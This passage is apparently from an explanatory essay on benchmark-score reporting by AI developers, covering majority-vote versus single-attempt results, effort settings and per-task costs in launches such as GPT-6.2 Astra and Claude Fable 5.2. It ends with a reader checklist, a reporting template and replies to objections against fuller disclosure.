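| 32 worked answers with Google's rule | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4's headline score used one answer per question, while Gemini's used 32. Google's claim that Gemini beat human experts depended on the 32-answer method. A plain majority vote over 32 answers gave Gemini only 85.0%, so the rule for choosing the final answer mattered more than the number of samples. Google disclosed everything a careful reader needed, but not in the headline comparison.

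In February 2025, OpenAI employees objected to xAI's chart of scores on the 2025 AIME because it included a majority-vote result for Grok 3 but not for OpenAI's o3-mini. The chart showed Grok 3 at 93.3%, with a lighter section at the top of the bar for the gain from a majority vote over 64 attempts. It showed o3-mini (high effort) at 86.5%, its score for single attempts. Grok 3 scored 77.3% with single attempts, nine points behind o3-mini on the only measure that covered both models. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similar charts. OpenAI had shown 64-vote results for o1, but in comparisons among its own models.

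The third case is harder to resolve. In December 2024, OpenAI said that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, when no other model had reached 2%. Its chief research officer said at the presentation that the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", but OpenAI did not give the number of attempts or the cost. Epoch AI, which had built the benchmark, tested o3 after its release in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%.

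Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more compute, and noted that the two tests covered different sets of problems (180 and 290). The released o3 was also a different model from the December preview, as the ARC-AGI results had shown. Both scores may well be correct, but the tests differed in up to four ways, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much of the 15-point gap came from differences in compute.

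### What developers disclosed in November 2026

Launch claims now often mention cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that both models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work.

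*跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, gives more detail. Astra's 78.3% came from XHigh, its second-highest effort setting. At the highest, Max, it scored 77.6%. The difference may be noise, but reporting the better of two settings is a mild form of choosing the best attempt. OpenAI's chart also included Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 77.4% at $4.60 per task, compared with $4.47 for Astra. 极客公园 points out that the announcement's text did not mention this near tie.

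OpenAI stated in a footnote that Fable's result excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over. Even if Fable had solved all nine, it would have caught up with Astra only if the whole benchmark had fewer than about 45 tasks, so the exclusion needs less scrutiny than the cost comparison. That comparison implies that Fable cost about $90 per task, but a model's cost depends heavily on its effort setting. In independent tests at maximum effort, Fable averaged $26.54 per task and Astra about $4, or 15% as much, and Fable scored higher.

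Anthropic gave Fable's results at two effort settings for FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a project's maintainers would accept an AI's code changes. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Fable scored 45.3% at High effort and 49.1% at Xhigh. The best result for Claude Opus 5.5 was 45.5%, and Anthropic said that Fable at High came close to that score for roughly half the cost per task. Fable's input and output prices are twice those of Opus, so a buyer who looked only at the price list would have expected Fable to cost more per task, but it must have used far fewer tokens.

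Other parts of Anthropic's launch table are harder to use. Vonk found that half of the 14 rows had no score for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon. In the cybersecurity and biology rows, the numbers in the Fable column came from Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer safeguards, so most customers can't get those results. A separate chart showed Fable and Opus using about 1,000 agents for 30 hours to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its caption honestly states that each model had only a single run, which is too few to treat the difference between the two curves as reliable.

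An announcement can disclose one result well and another poorly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, gives both score and time for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. But the opening paragraph reports Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without naming the scaffold, although Astra scored far lower with ARC Prize's standard scaffold.

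Google has separated single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores more clearly since the Gemini Ultra dispute. Its March 2025 table for Gemini 2.5 Pro put them in separate rows, listing Grok 3's AIME score as 77.3% for a single attempt and 93.3% for multiple attempts. Every developer could easily copy this format.

Outsiders are still dissatisfied with what published scores disclose. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the same week of September 2026. Marie (2026) noted in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the published scores made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look like the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6. Marie thinks that picture is too simple, and blames the lack of information about scaffolds, prompts, tools and sampling.

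Official guidance does not yet settle what to report alongside a benchmark score. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft on automated benchmark evaluations that covers choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results, but following it is voluntary. The NAAIMES guidance, which explains how effort settings affect scores and costs, is also advisory. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to give their safety evaluators enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs, but their full reports go to the EU's AI Office, not to the public.

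### A checklist for readers

The order of the questions below matters because the later answers mean little without the earlier ones. For example, a cost of $5 per task could cover one attempt or 64.

1. Which model and effort setting produced the score? The answer should include the exact version, the scaffold, and any safeguards or fallback model. If the developer tried several settings, readers need the results for all of them.
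2. How many attempts did the system make at each task, and did the score average them, require one success or require all to succeed?
3. Who chose the answer that counted? If the answer key or the hidden tests did, most users will get less.
4. What feedback did the system receive before its final answer, and did any of it come from the answer key?
5. What was the cap on tokens, turns, time or money, and how many attempts reached it? If many did, a low score may reflect the cap more than the model.
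6. How much did the system spend in total, including discarded attempts and the model that selected the answer? For closed models, the hidden reasoning tokens will be the provider's own figure.
7. Did the rival systems have the same attempts, feedback and cap? If not, the reader should look for a pair of results that match, as in the Gemini and Grok cases, and ignore the headline gap.
8. Was the score still rising at the largest budget? If it was, or if nobody checked, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

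A missing answer limits what a reader can conclude from a score, even if the score is correct. A reader needs the answers to questions 2 and 3 to know what the score measures. If questions 5 and 8 are unanswered, the score is weak evidence that a model can't do something. If question 7 is unanswered, a lead over a rival means little.

### The checklist applied to Claude Fable 5.2

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.2 a score of 65, the highest on its index. The answers in this table come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and the testing rules in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

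| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Model and effort | Fable 5.2 at max effort, with its default fallback |
| Attempts | One, three or five per task, depending on the benchmark, with results averaged |
| Who chose the answer | No selection among attempts |
| Feedback | None from the graders on the long office assignments; agents can run code and see the output |
| Cap | 500 turns on office assignments and 50 on business workflows; the most output tokens Anthropic allows |
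| Spending | 28.3 billion input and 275 million output tokens in total; $26.54 and 44.1 minutes per task |
| Rivals | Same tasks and prompts, but each developer's own limit on output tokens |
| Still rising? | One effort setting can't show this |

This is much better disclosure than most launch announcements offer, but a few details need care. The testing rules allow up to 30 retries, but only when a call to the model fails for technical reasons, not when the answer is wrong. The dollar figure uses each model's typical rate of cached input instead of the rate during the test, so it estimates a normal bill rather than the exact cost of the run. Each model attempts the long office assignments only once, which makes small differences between models less certain.

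Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra just behind Fable. Astra scored 62 and Fable 65, but Fable cost 6.6 times as much per task. Some buyers would gladly pay that for work that only Fable can finish, but they can't tell from the average score whether their own work requires it.

The last question matters most for anyone who plans to run Fable more cheaply. In Anthropic's FrontierCode results, the model's score rose by 3.8 points between High and Xhigh effort. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) concludes that the model makes sense only at high effort and is less efficient at medium and low settings. However, The Decoder reports that with Claude Opus 5 a higher setting can cost more and give worse results. The score of 65 therefore may not apply to Fable at medium effort.

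### A short reporting template

One paragraph can answer all eight questions. This example describes an invented model:

> Model X 2.1 at high effort, in version 1.4 of its public scaffold, solved 62.0% of the 500 tasks in Benchmark Z (version 3), averaged over four attempts per task. Each attempt submitted one answer, with no selection among attempts. The agent could run the project's visible tests but could not see results from the hidden ones. Each attempt could use up to 5 million tokens, and 6% reached the cap. The average attempt took 18 minutes and used 90,000 tokens of new input (all written to the cache), 2.1 million cache reads and 30,000 output tokens, of which 22,000 were reasoning. The average attempt cost $1.42 at the list prices of 1 December 2026, and all 2,000 attempts cost about $2,835. Both comparison models used the same scaffold, number of attempts and token cap. Raising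 the cap from 2.5 to 5 million tokens raised the score by 0.8 points.

The paragraph should come with a file that lists each attempt's result, token count and reason for stopping. Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer a format for summarizing the whole evaluation, which includes total tokens, the number of failures of each type, the run date and the exact software environment. The date matters because providers sometimes change the model behind a name without announcing it. The format has no entries for individual attempts, oracle feedback or how the score changed with the budget, so an evaluator would have to record these separately.

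### Objections to fuller disclosure

Testing at several budgets is expensive, and requiring it could shut out small research groups. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that running the tests in Artificial Analysis' index cost $1,498 for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The Decoder reports a cost of $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. For Fable 5.2 at max effort, the total is at least $16,660 at list prices, with $11,000 for output tokens and at least $5,660 for input, even if every input token came from the cache. These figures cover different versions of the index, but few university groups could afford to run the latest version even once.

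The cost of a sweep is a good reason not to require one from everyone, but evaluators can still report what a single run spent, since the provider returns token counts with every response and a short script can save them. A sweep also costs less than it might seem, because the lower settings are cheaper. If each setting costs half as much as the one above it, five settings together cost less than twice as much as the top one alone. If an agent isn't told its budget, an evaluator can get the scores for smaller budgets from the same long attempts at no extra cost. Disclosure may even help small groups, since it sometimes shows that a rival's lead comes from a budget they could never match.

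Companies may also regard costs as commercially sensitive. A developer can fairly keep its own running costs secret, because they would show competitors its profit margin. But readers need only token counts and list prices, which any customer can obtain by running the same test. Such figures are also hard to call secret when OpenAI uses them in its own advertising. The objection is stronger for a model that isn't yet on sale and has no price, but the developer can still report the number of attempts, the method of choosing the answer and the tokens or time per task. Those details could have prevented much of the confusion over o3's FrontierMath score.

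The remaining objection, that most readers want one number, is reasonable. A launch table with 14 benchmarks and five models would need 70 curves under Brown's proposal to plot performance against compute. But a single number can carry a short label, such as "49.1%, one attempt, Xhigh effort, $12 per task" (the attempt count and price are invented). The full curves can go in an appendix, and the headline result needs a curve only when the ranking changes with the compute budget. If the curve is flat and every system had the same budget, one number is enough.
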